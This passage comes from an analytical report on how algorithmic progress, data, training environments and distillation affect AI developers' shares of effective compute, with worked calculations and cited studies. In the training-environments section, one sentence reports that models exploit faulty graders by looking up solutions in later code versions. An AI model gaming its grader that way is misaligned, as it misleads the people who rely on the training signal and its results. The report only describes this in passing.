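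The same doubt applies to the LSTM result, whose slope may reflect the settings as well as the design, since far fewer people have worked on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers. The MIT group gave both the same tuning effort, which is fair, but they accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope.

### The same models, 63 percent or zero

When an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The design stays the same each year, but training compute increases. The paper estimates that frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year.

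These models become about 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. They are always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the annual improvement by that measure is 0 percent. Nobody in the example invents anything, so a developer could report rapid efficiency growth against an old reference for years without improving its methods.

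The figure of 0 percent depends on the researchers' assumption, based on other papers, that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the gain keeps rising with compute. If the studies are right, the dense Transformer is another old reference against which unchanged methods appear to improve as compute grows.

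### What scale dependence does to a share

The reference algorithm cancels out of a share of effective compute only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. None of these papers calculates shares of compute from scale-dependent gains, so the calculation below is an illustration using their numbers.

Suppose a new method's gain over an old one is kC^δ, where C is the compute in the new method's training run and k and δ are constants. In units of the old method, effective compute is then

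kC^δ × C = kC^(1+δ)

If one developer has R times as much raw compute as another and both use the new method, k cancels and the ratio of their effective compute is R^(1+δ).

Two points are enough to estimate δ. Epoch AI quotes the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, from the first version of the paper, as 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Taking both as the Transformer's compute,

δ = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

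A raw ratio of 4:1 then becomes 4^1.42, or about 7:1, and the larger developer's share rises from 80 to 88 percent. The fitted slopes in the current version imply a δ of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, which gives almost the same ratio. The 63 percent growth rate implies a δ of 0.34, which gives a ratio of 6.4:1.

Measured in units of the Transformer, the ratio is still 4:1. Both developers use Transformers, so neither has an advantage in method. The 7:1 ratio compares the compute they would need to get the same results with LSTMs, which neither will go back to, so 4:1 is the useful figure for comparing today's developers.

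The distortion is smaller among the leading American labs because their stocks of chips are closer in size. If each put the same fraction of its end-2025 chips into one training run, a δ of 0.42 would raise OpenAI's share of the five-developer total from 28 to 32 percent and cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to 7 percent.

A scale-dependent method has a larger effect when only one developer has it. Take the same 4:1 ratio and a new method that gives a gain of 2× at the small developer's scale, with δ at 0.42. At the large developer's scale the gain is 2 × 4^0.42, or about 3.6×. The table gives the ratio of the large developer's effective compute to the small one's:

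| Who has the new method | In units of the old method | In units of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4:1 | 2.7:1 |
| Both | 7.2:1 | 4:1 |
| Only the large developer | 14:1 | 6.5:1 |
| Only the small developer | 2:1 | 1.6:1 |

When both developers use the same method, that method is the natural unit and the raw ratio is correct. When they use different methods, both columns are correct but measure different things. If only the large developer has the new method, the small one would need 14 times its present compute to catch up using the old method. The large developer could match the small one's model with a little less than a sixth of its own compute. No single ratio describes both facts, so when developers' methods scale differently, an estimate of effective compute has to state which method its unit refers to.

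The same invention also gives the developer with more compute a larger gain. In the old units, it multiplies the large developer's effective compute by 3.6 and the small developer's by 2.

### Do larger developers gain more?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets, and that new architectures could increase inequality between developers. When efficiency gains are measured relative to an LSTM, this follows arithmetically because the gain rises with compute. Whether it matters to developers who all use Transformers depends on how much a given lead in compute improves performance.

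Suppose one developer has four times as much compute as another. If both use LSTMs, the fitted exponent of 0.067 puts the larger developer's reducible loss (the part above 1.9) 9 percent below the smaller one's. If both use Transformers, the steeper curve, with an exponent of 0.093, puts it 12 percent below. The researchers are right in this sense, and the gap in capability can widen even when compute shares stay the same.

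The widening is less clear in absolute loss. A Transformer has less reducible loss left than an LSTM, so 12 percent of the Transformer's can be less than 9 percent of the LSTM's. With these exponents, that happens once the Transformer's gain passes about 100×. The paper's estimate for 2023 is 352×, so at that scale the switch to Transformers would have slightly narrowed the absolute gap between the two developers.

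Three of the same researchers argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) that such gaps will close in the long run. In their model, each extra unit of compute reduces loss by less, and they conclude that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. A steeper curve changes the timing but doesn't remove the diminishing returns. But this conclusion depends on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that scores on any measure with a ceiling, such as test accuracy, must converge however fast they rise. Two developers' models that score 98 and 99 percent may still differ greatly on harder work.

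Large developers may also have an advantage in finding scale-dependent methods. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was only about 6×, and a method whose gain grows faster with scale could start out worse than the one it replaces. A developer that can run only small tests might discard it. Forethought adds that large gains are hard to miss, because if a new design is potentially 1,000 times better at some scale, even a clumsy version that is only 100 times better stands out. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer with enough compute for large tests can avoid both mistakes, and this advantage raises its share of effective compute until others learn the result.

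Not all progress follows this pattern. The steepening measured so far comes from two changes, the Transformer and the rebalancing of model size against data, and every leading developer has had both for years. The later Transformer improvements that the MIT group tested barely changed the slope. Filtering the training data may even favour small developers. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at low compute, but not filtering works best when there is enough compute. Researchers have largely not measured how the effects of post-training depend on scale.

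The strongest evidence against the claim is that large gains have occurred without larger training runs. Epoch AI observes in its newsletter that capabilities improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little. Gains that appear only with more compute can't explain this. Ho compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute, and the inferred gain of 2× to 5× a year compounds over five years to between 32× and about 3,100×. In the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebalancing and all the later changes to the Transformer combined give only about 25× at roughly GPT-3's level of compute. Something else must account for the rest, most likely better data or distillation, and a developer can benefit from either without owning more chips.

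## Counting data, user feedback and training environments

Better data can improve a model's performance without more chips or a new design. Analysts can express the gain as a compute multiplier, C′/C, where C is the compute used with the better data and C′ is the compute the same method would need to match the result with ordinary public data.

Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the scaling law. They trained translation and language models on text with different amounts of added noise. With cleaner text, a smaller model could reach the same loss using less compute, though moderate noise did little harm.

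### When no amount of compute is enough

The multiplier exists only if more compute on the public data would eventually give the same result. On a fixed body of text, extra compute lowers the loss toward a floor F and never below it. A simple version of the curve is

L = F + aC^(−γ)

where a and γ are constants. Matching a rival's loss L* then takes

C′ = (a / (L* − F))^(1/γ)

As L* approaches the floor, C′ grows without limit. At or below the floor, no C′ exists and the multiplier is undefined. A developer then can't reach that level without the rival's data, however many chips it has.

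For example, say the floor is 2.0, a public-data model has a loss of 2.4, and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above the floor. A rival model that reaches 2.2 with the same compute has a multiplier of 100. At 2.1 the multiplier is 10,000, and at 2.05 it is a million. A small error in the floor greatly changes these figures. If the floor is really 2.05, the multiplier for a loss of 2.1 is about 400,000 instead of 10,000.

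In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimated such floors for models trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text and enlarging the model lowered the loss at first, but then raised it because the models fitted the training text too closely. A much stronger penalty on large parameters, up to 30 times the usual setting, fixed this. The loss then fell smoothly with model size toward an estimated floor of 3.43.

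Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, lowered the floor to 3.34, and retuning lowered it further to 3.27. Three such models together already beat 3.43, which by this estimate no single model trained with the earlier method could do at any size. The three-model ensemble therefore has an undefined multiplier relative to that method, even though it takes little compute to train. A single model with 300 million parameters also beat 3.43 when it learned from the outputs of an eight-model ensemble.

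So the floor depends on the method as well as the data, and a better algorithm can sometimes replace data that a developer lacks. When the compute multiplier is undefined, an analyst can still state the gain in tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best method needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one. They also estimate that web text grows 3 percent a year while pretraining compute (compute for the main training run) grows fourfold, so developers will reach these floors more often.

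A developer can stretch its text by repeating it or by having a model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, include this in the scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the fresh text, D′ is the repeated or paraphrased text, and η is the value of a token in D′ relative to one in D, from 0 to 1. In the experiments, η fell as D′ grew, so the total benefit levelled off. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, the fitted formula implies that repetition can add the equivalent of at most about 48 billion fresh tokens, or four times the original text. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the limit is about 1.5 times the original text. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 600 million parameters.

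Whether a shortage of data can be stated as a multiplier also depends on what is missing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes quantity (more of the same kind of data), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills absent from the existing data). Shortages of quantity and quality can often be stated as multipliers, but missing coverage is more likely to be a condition of entry. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* gives an extreme example. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, because it had learned only from games of Go. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this point because it sells training environments, but the example is sound.

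### Public data and public methods, 2019 to 2025

Dwarkesh Patel announced an experiment to separate gains due to data from gains due to algorithms in *Ryan Greenblatt* (Patel and Greenblatt, 2026), a podcast debate with the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Patel was running the experiment with Jerry Han, a college student, and the results came out in September 2026.

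Patel and Han chose one public body of text and one published model recipe, meaning the model's design, optimiser and training settings, for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The texts run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

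They trained all 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also repeated training runs at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, to plot performance against compute. A model's loss depends on the text it learned from, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to a 12.0× increase in compute, and the change in recipes to a 3.7× increase.

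Multiplying the 12× gain from data by the 3.7× gain from recipes gives 44×, but Patel and Han report a measured joint gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That leaves only 1.25× for the recipes if data accounts for 12×, or about 4× for data if the recipes account for 3.7×. The claim that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models therefore depends on measuring each separately, and multiplying the two overstates a developer's combined gain about threefold.

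Patel and Han, who ran each combination only once, still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. That result is compatible with a joint gain well below the sum of the separate gains, because an interaction that mainly affects the newest recipes and texts would account for little of the variation across the whole grid.

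The choice of test also matters. The Pile, whose 22 sources include medical papers, court opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think those sources may have helped little on questions about ordinary English, so the ranking might change on a legal or medical test.

They acknowledge the limits of the experiment. Their models were tiny, and larger ones may gain less from filtering because they have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. Much model research went into making large training runs stable and affordable, and small runs can't measure the effect of that work. The texts were all public and mostly came from the same crawl of the web, so the 12× figure excludes data from paid experts, synthetic data and everything after pretraining.

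Both the texts and the recipes are public, so these gains mostly cancel out when calculating a developer's share of compute. But a developer using text prepared with last year's methods would need about 50% more compute to keep up, because data improved by 1.51× a year in this experiment.

### How much algorithmic progress is really data progress

Beren Millidge had proposed almost the same experiment and expected the data to account for most of the gain. Forecasters usually subtract the contribution of compute from AI progress and call the rest algorithmic progress. Millidge argues that this credits algorithms for a lot of work on data, and that forecasts should treat compute, algorithms and data as separate inputs.

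Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite a nearly identical design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tasks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If this account is right, much of Qwen3's multiplier applies only to the kinds of task its data targeted.

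Epoch AI finds the argument plausible because model designs have changed too little to explain the measured gains on their own. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet their algorithms don't look very different.

Several findings count against attributing nearly all the progress to data. Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year excludes the models they knew to be distilled. A commenter on Millidge's post cites a project to speed up the training of a small GPT-2, in which algorithmic changes cut compute by a factor of about 10. Millidge accepts that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through better optimisers and new designs from DeepSeek and Google.

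The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* can't settle the question. Another commenter noted that the architecture and training changes in that paper explained all but a factor of three of the 22,000× gain, which would leave at most 3× for data over 11 years. The commenter doubted that data's contribution was so limited, because both figures are based on loss and better data may improve performance on actual tasks much more. One of the paper's researchers agreed that the link between loss and task performance is poorly understood, and added that the paper doesn't claim data must explain the remaining factor of three.

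Part of the disagreement is over how to classify an improvement. Greenblatt counts the step from OpenWebText to a better-filtered collection as algorithmic, because researchers made it by running experiments on GPUs and no expert had to write anything new. For shares of compute, whether rivals can copy the improvement matters more than how it is classified. They can copy a published filter as easily as a published optimiser, but if a set of expert solutions is private, they would have to collect or buy their own.

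### Expert-written and proprietary data

Developers buy or license text that isn't on the open web, and they pay specialists to write new material. A lawyer or physician may write a difficult question with a worked answer, or grade a model's answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce the worked answers. A record of how someone did the work can matter more than the finished product. For example, the web contains plenty of finished financial models but few records of someone building one step by step. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

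Spending on this work is growing fast. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent in a year, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. About 91 percent of that revenue, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. That is 6 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the same months, though Mercor is one of several such suppliers.

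Hourly pay is another sign of demand. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys. In PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Mercor's chief executive claims that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. The claim is consistent with Mercor's revenue, but the company has a commercial interest in making it because it sells that knowledge.

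These figures measure what developers pay, and an analyst can't work out a compute multiplier from them. Better training methods can also replace some of the data. Kim and colleagues continued training small models on mathematical text, and an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion. A developer with 18 times as much mathematical text could therefore lose its advantage to a rival with a better method, at least for small models.

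Bought data is also often available to competitors. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also wants Chinese model developers as clients. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs already spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers. A supplier may write different material for each customer, but all of them can buy the work of the same experts.

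### Feedback from users

A developer with many users can see what they do with its models' answers. When a programmer accepts a suggested edit, the developer can record a success and reward the model for similar edits. If the programmer corrects the edit first, the developer can use the corrected version as an example for fine-tuning. The developer can also use logs of requests that users repeat or abandon to identify skills the model lacks and decide what data to make next.

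User feedback can capture differences in quality that automatic tests miss. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups that build training environments. One researcher told them that many programs can pass the same tests even though some are better engineered. When a user keeps one working program and rejects another, the developer gets information about that difference without paying a grader.

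Useful information doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users. Many users ask for the same things, and some accept an answer because it sounds right. A popular consumer chatbot may produce few examples of the specialised work that businesses pay for, and business customers may refuse to let a developer train on their records.

Barber and Denain name Cursor, which makes a programming tool, as a developer that can build training tasks from user data, but they give no figure for how much this improves a model. To measure the improvement as a compute multiplier, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the user data, then test both versions on work outside the product. A higher acceptance rate for suggestions isn't enough to show improvement, because a model can raise the rate by making suggestions only when the task is easy. Without such a test, an outside estimator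 has no good basis for converting a large user base into an equivalent amount of compute, and should allow for a multiplier close to 1.

### Training environments

Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to attempt, a grader to score the attempts, and an environment for the model to act in, such as a folder of code or a copy of a travel website. A task might be to fix a bug so that the software passes its tests, or to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often contains only one.

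A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said developers might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. An environment that is a valuable purchase for one developer could therefore be nearly worthless to another. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64, while a weaker model that succeeds in 0.1 percent has a 6 percent chance.

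Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack can cost about $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For comparison, OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2026 was about $19 billion.

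Developers need both compute and environments for reinforcement learning. At those prices, a budget of $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of it went on the environments around them. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on all of them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. If a developer has too few useful tasks, doubling its chips would double its raw compute but add little capability until it had more tasks. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that this was the case for reinforcement learning in May 2025, and guessed that companies then had enough compute for runs about 30 times the size of the one behind OpenAI's o3.

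The gains from this kind of training can be large. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that training after the main run drove 18 months of improvement. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better environments and how much came from the extra compute OpenAI used on them.

The quality of environments also varies widely. Models learn to exploit faulty graders, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because their copies of websites are full of bugs. Spending on environments, or the number of them, can therefore overstate how much useful training a developer has bought.

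The size of any multiplier also depends on transfer, meaning how much training on one task improves performance on others. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than other kinds. Forethought also considers generalisation from reinforcement learning fairly limited. Greenblatt is more optimistic, because models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even in areas where answers are hard to grade. But those models had more compute and better pretraining, so their general improvement doesn't show how much skill transferred from the training environments. If transfer is weak, a developer needs a separate multiplier for each field, because a single average would overstate its lead in some fields and understate it in others.

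### Whether the advantage lasts

Patel thinks much recent progress depends on expert judgement that companies have collected at great expense. Patel argues that improving GPT-3.5's programming in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. The amounts developers are willing to pay support this view. Patel cites a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

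Greenblatt argues that training environments improved after 2024 mainly because developers learned which ones to build and used AI to build them. Greenblatt thinks removing the last two doublings of expert-made data would make little difference, and guesses that leading developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replies that oil makes up only about 1.5 percent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it.

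Both arguments can be right, because expert data could be essential even if the last hundred million dollars' worth adds little, and shares of compute depend on differences between developers. Greenblatt has since estimated that progress would be less than 25 percent slower if each company's spending on expert-made data stayed at about $100 million a year. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend an average of $83 million each with American suppliers. If Greenblatt is right, their lower spending on data would explain only a small part of any gap with American developers. However, the 25 percent figure is a personal judgement that nobody has tested.

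Greenblatt's view of AI-built environments has also changed quickly. In September 2025, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, and saw little sign that this would change soon. By August 2026, Greenblatt thought they were fairly good at it when given an idea of what to build. If so, the scarce input is knowing what to build, which gives a developer an advantage only until others learn it.

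Synthetic data could further reduce the need for human experts, but the evidence is mixed. Qin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rephrased web text made pretraining about 3× faster, or 5× to 10× faster when it made up about 30 percent of the mixture. Their own fitted law implies that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. They used a small model to write the paraphrases and did not count its compute, so a stronger model might produce better results but would also use more compute.

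Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once it reaches the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can draw on what experts already know. After that, AI systems must produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking longer about each problem. Forethought thinks this will slow progress but not stop it. Because making such data takes a strong model and a lot of compute, a developer's data advantage would then tend to follow its compute. Its share of raw FLOP would therefore be a better guide to its capability than it is while human expertise is scarce.

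Some training environments are harder for rivals to buy. Barber and Denain report that developers are building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Others work with the companies that own the software, as Anthropic does with Benchling in biology and OpenAI does with Shopify and Stripe in shopping. An environment start-up can also sell to one customer exclusively, for four to five times the usual price. A seller would ask about that much if it otherwise expected four or five buyers, which suggests that rivals often end up with the same environments.

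User feedback may be the longest-lasting advantage, since a rival can't buy another company's users from a supplier, but it is also the one whose size we have the least evidence about. Even private data can leak into a rival's model if the rival trains on the outputs of a model that learned from that data.

### What an outside estimator can observe

Outsiders can see suppliers' reported revenue, advertised pay, acquisitions, partnerships and job postings. These show where developers are investing, but they leave out most in-house work and don't show how much a model learned. Suppliers may not know how much a model learned either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much to produce examples for fine-tuning.

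Before adding a multiplier for data, an analyst has to check how the software efficiency estimate was made. If it comes from the scores and training compute of a developer's released models, it already includes the effect of the data those models learned from. For example, if two developers have equal hardware and one gets twice as much from its compute, that developer has 67 percent of their combined effective compute. Multiplying by another 1.5 for private data would raise its share to 75 percent and count the same advantage twice. A separate data factor makes sense if the efficiency estimate comes from experiments on public text, or if the developer has acquired important data since its last release.

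Even then, the size of the factor is a guess, so the estimator should show how much the result depends on it. OpenAI had 28 percent of the five leading American developers' raw compute at the end of 2025. If its private data made each operation worth 1.5 times as much as its rivals', and their software was otherwise equal, its effective share would be 37 percent. That 1.5 is about the gain from one year's improvement in public data in Patel and Han's experiment, and nobody has measured OpenAI's actual advantage. If a rival lacks the data to do some kind of work at all, no factor can represent the difference, and the estimator should list that work separately.

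## Estimating how fast efficiency gains reach other developers

An efficiency gain changes shares of effective compute only while some developers have it and others don't. The time a rival takes to match a developer's model gives some evidence of how long that difference lasts. But a rival can also be late because it has fewer chips, so the delay doesn't directly measure how slowly methods spread.

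### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens when training gets cheaper for everyone. In their model, hardware prices determine how many operations a budget i buys, and algorithms determine how much performance p those operations produce:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

When either function improves, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer that spends the same amount as before reaches a higher level (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and doesn't belong in a software multiplier.

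In a hypothetical example, three developers keep their training runs at 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, while everyone's methods become ten times as efficient each year. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points on an invented index.

| Developer | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (10²⁶ FLOP) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Medium (10²⁵ FLOP) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
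| Small (10²⁴ FLOP) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose a model can find security flaws in software by itself once it scores 30. Nobody has such a model at the start. The large developer gets one after one year, the medium one after two and the small one after three. At three years the large developer has reached 50, so its lead over the small one is still 20 points. The three developers' shares of effective compute also stay equal to their shares of raw compute, at about 90, 9 and 1 percent.

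The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. If the index stopped at 40, the medium developer would catch up with the large one after three years. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and had almost no room left to improve. Quickly diminishing returns have a similar effect. In both cases, the gap in capability closes while the shares of effective compute stay the same.

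The leader's advantage grows if the leader increases its spending faster than others do. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The advantage also grows if the leader keeps its methods secret. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that every developer gets each improvement at once, but they doubt this is true. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this information for GPT-4.

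### How a method reaches a rival

Every developer can read a published method on the day it appears, but using it takes longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) allows about three months for a new training run, plus the time a developer needs to find out what works. Publication also helps the leading developers. DeepSeek has published MLA, which reduces the memory that attention needs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Developers with far more chips than DeepSeek can use both.

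A rival can sometimes rebuild a method from hints. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar system within seven months. It scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the compute. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

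When a developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with the hardware to run the model immediately gains its capabilities. Other developers learn only part of the method, because the weights reveal the model's design but not its training data or the failed experiments behind it. They can also continue training the released model without paying for the original training run.

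People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way efficiency gains spread, though they don't estimate how fast it happens. Richer companies probably benefit more from these moves. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

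Distillation can be faster than any of these. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting Claude's outputs when Anthropic released a new model, and redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### The teacher's missing compute

Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Its developers couldn't have made it without BERT, so the two models together took 103 percent of BERT's compute. The usual accounting includes only DistilBERT's 3 percent, which gives an apparent efficiency gain of about 33×.

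DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, using about 4 billion tokens of examples. For a student with 7 billion parameters, one pass through those examples takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/24,000 of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. The smaller figure leaves out DeepSeek's compute for R1 and Alibaba's for the original Qwen model. The table gives some of Epoch AI's results. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

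| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student nearly matches its teacher, R1, on MATH but trails it by 24 points on AIME. An efficiency gain calculated from MATH alone would be enormous, but a poor guide to the student's other abilities. None of the students beats R1 on any of the three tests.

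Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad set of tasks severalfold, but not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so the factor of six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on the question. The student's compute alone is the right figure for estimating how much compute a rival would need to copy a model that is already on sale. To estimate what a developer could build with nothing to copy, an analyst has to remove the saving that came from the teacher. Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute matches the leader's model. The follower's methods appear ten times as efficient as the leader's, which would give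 it half of their combined effective compute. If distillation accounts for a factor of five in that gain, the follower's own methods are only twice as efficient, and its share is 17 percent.

After distilling from a teacher, a follower can improve the student with its own reinforcement learning, so the student can eventually match or surpass the teacher. But that stage takes environments and compute, and the follower can't rely on work already done to train the teacher.

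### What American laboratories allege

Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports that OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that attributed DeepSeek's progress partly to "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

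Going by these numbers, the companies seem to have received very different amounts of help. Epoch AI uses researcher Nathan Lambert's guess of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. For comparison, DeepSeek used 4 billion to distil R1. Lambert thinks an amount like MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's later training. The exchanges Anthropic found are much weaker evidence of a large saving for DeepSeek, although it may also have used other companies' models.

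Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also says distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, and cites this in support of export controls, which it has long favoured. It does not compare a model trained with Claude's outputs to one trained without them, so nobody can calculate a multiplier from its evidence.

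Later accusations are broader but don't fill this gap. American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September 2026, and Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called the charge an attempt to hold China back and said the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate but objects to unauthorised use. Authorisation matters legally but doesn't affect the student model's compute.

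Distillation may be hard to stop. Anthropic can ban accounts, but Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that rivals can also buy conversations from third parties.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The argument about distillation began with R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and built on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 6ND rule gives

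6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

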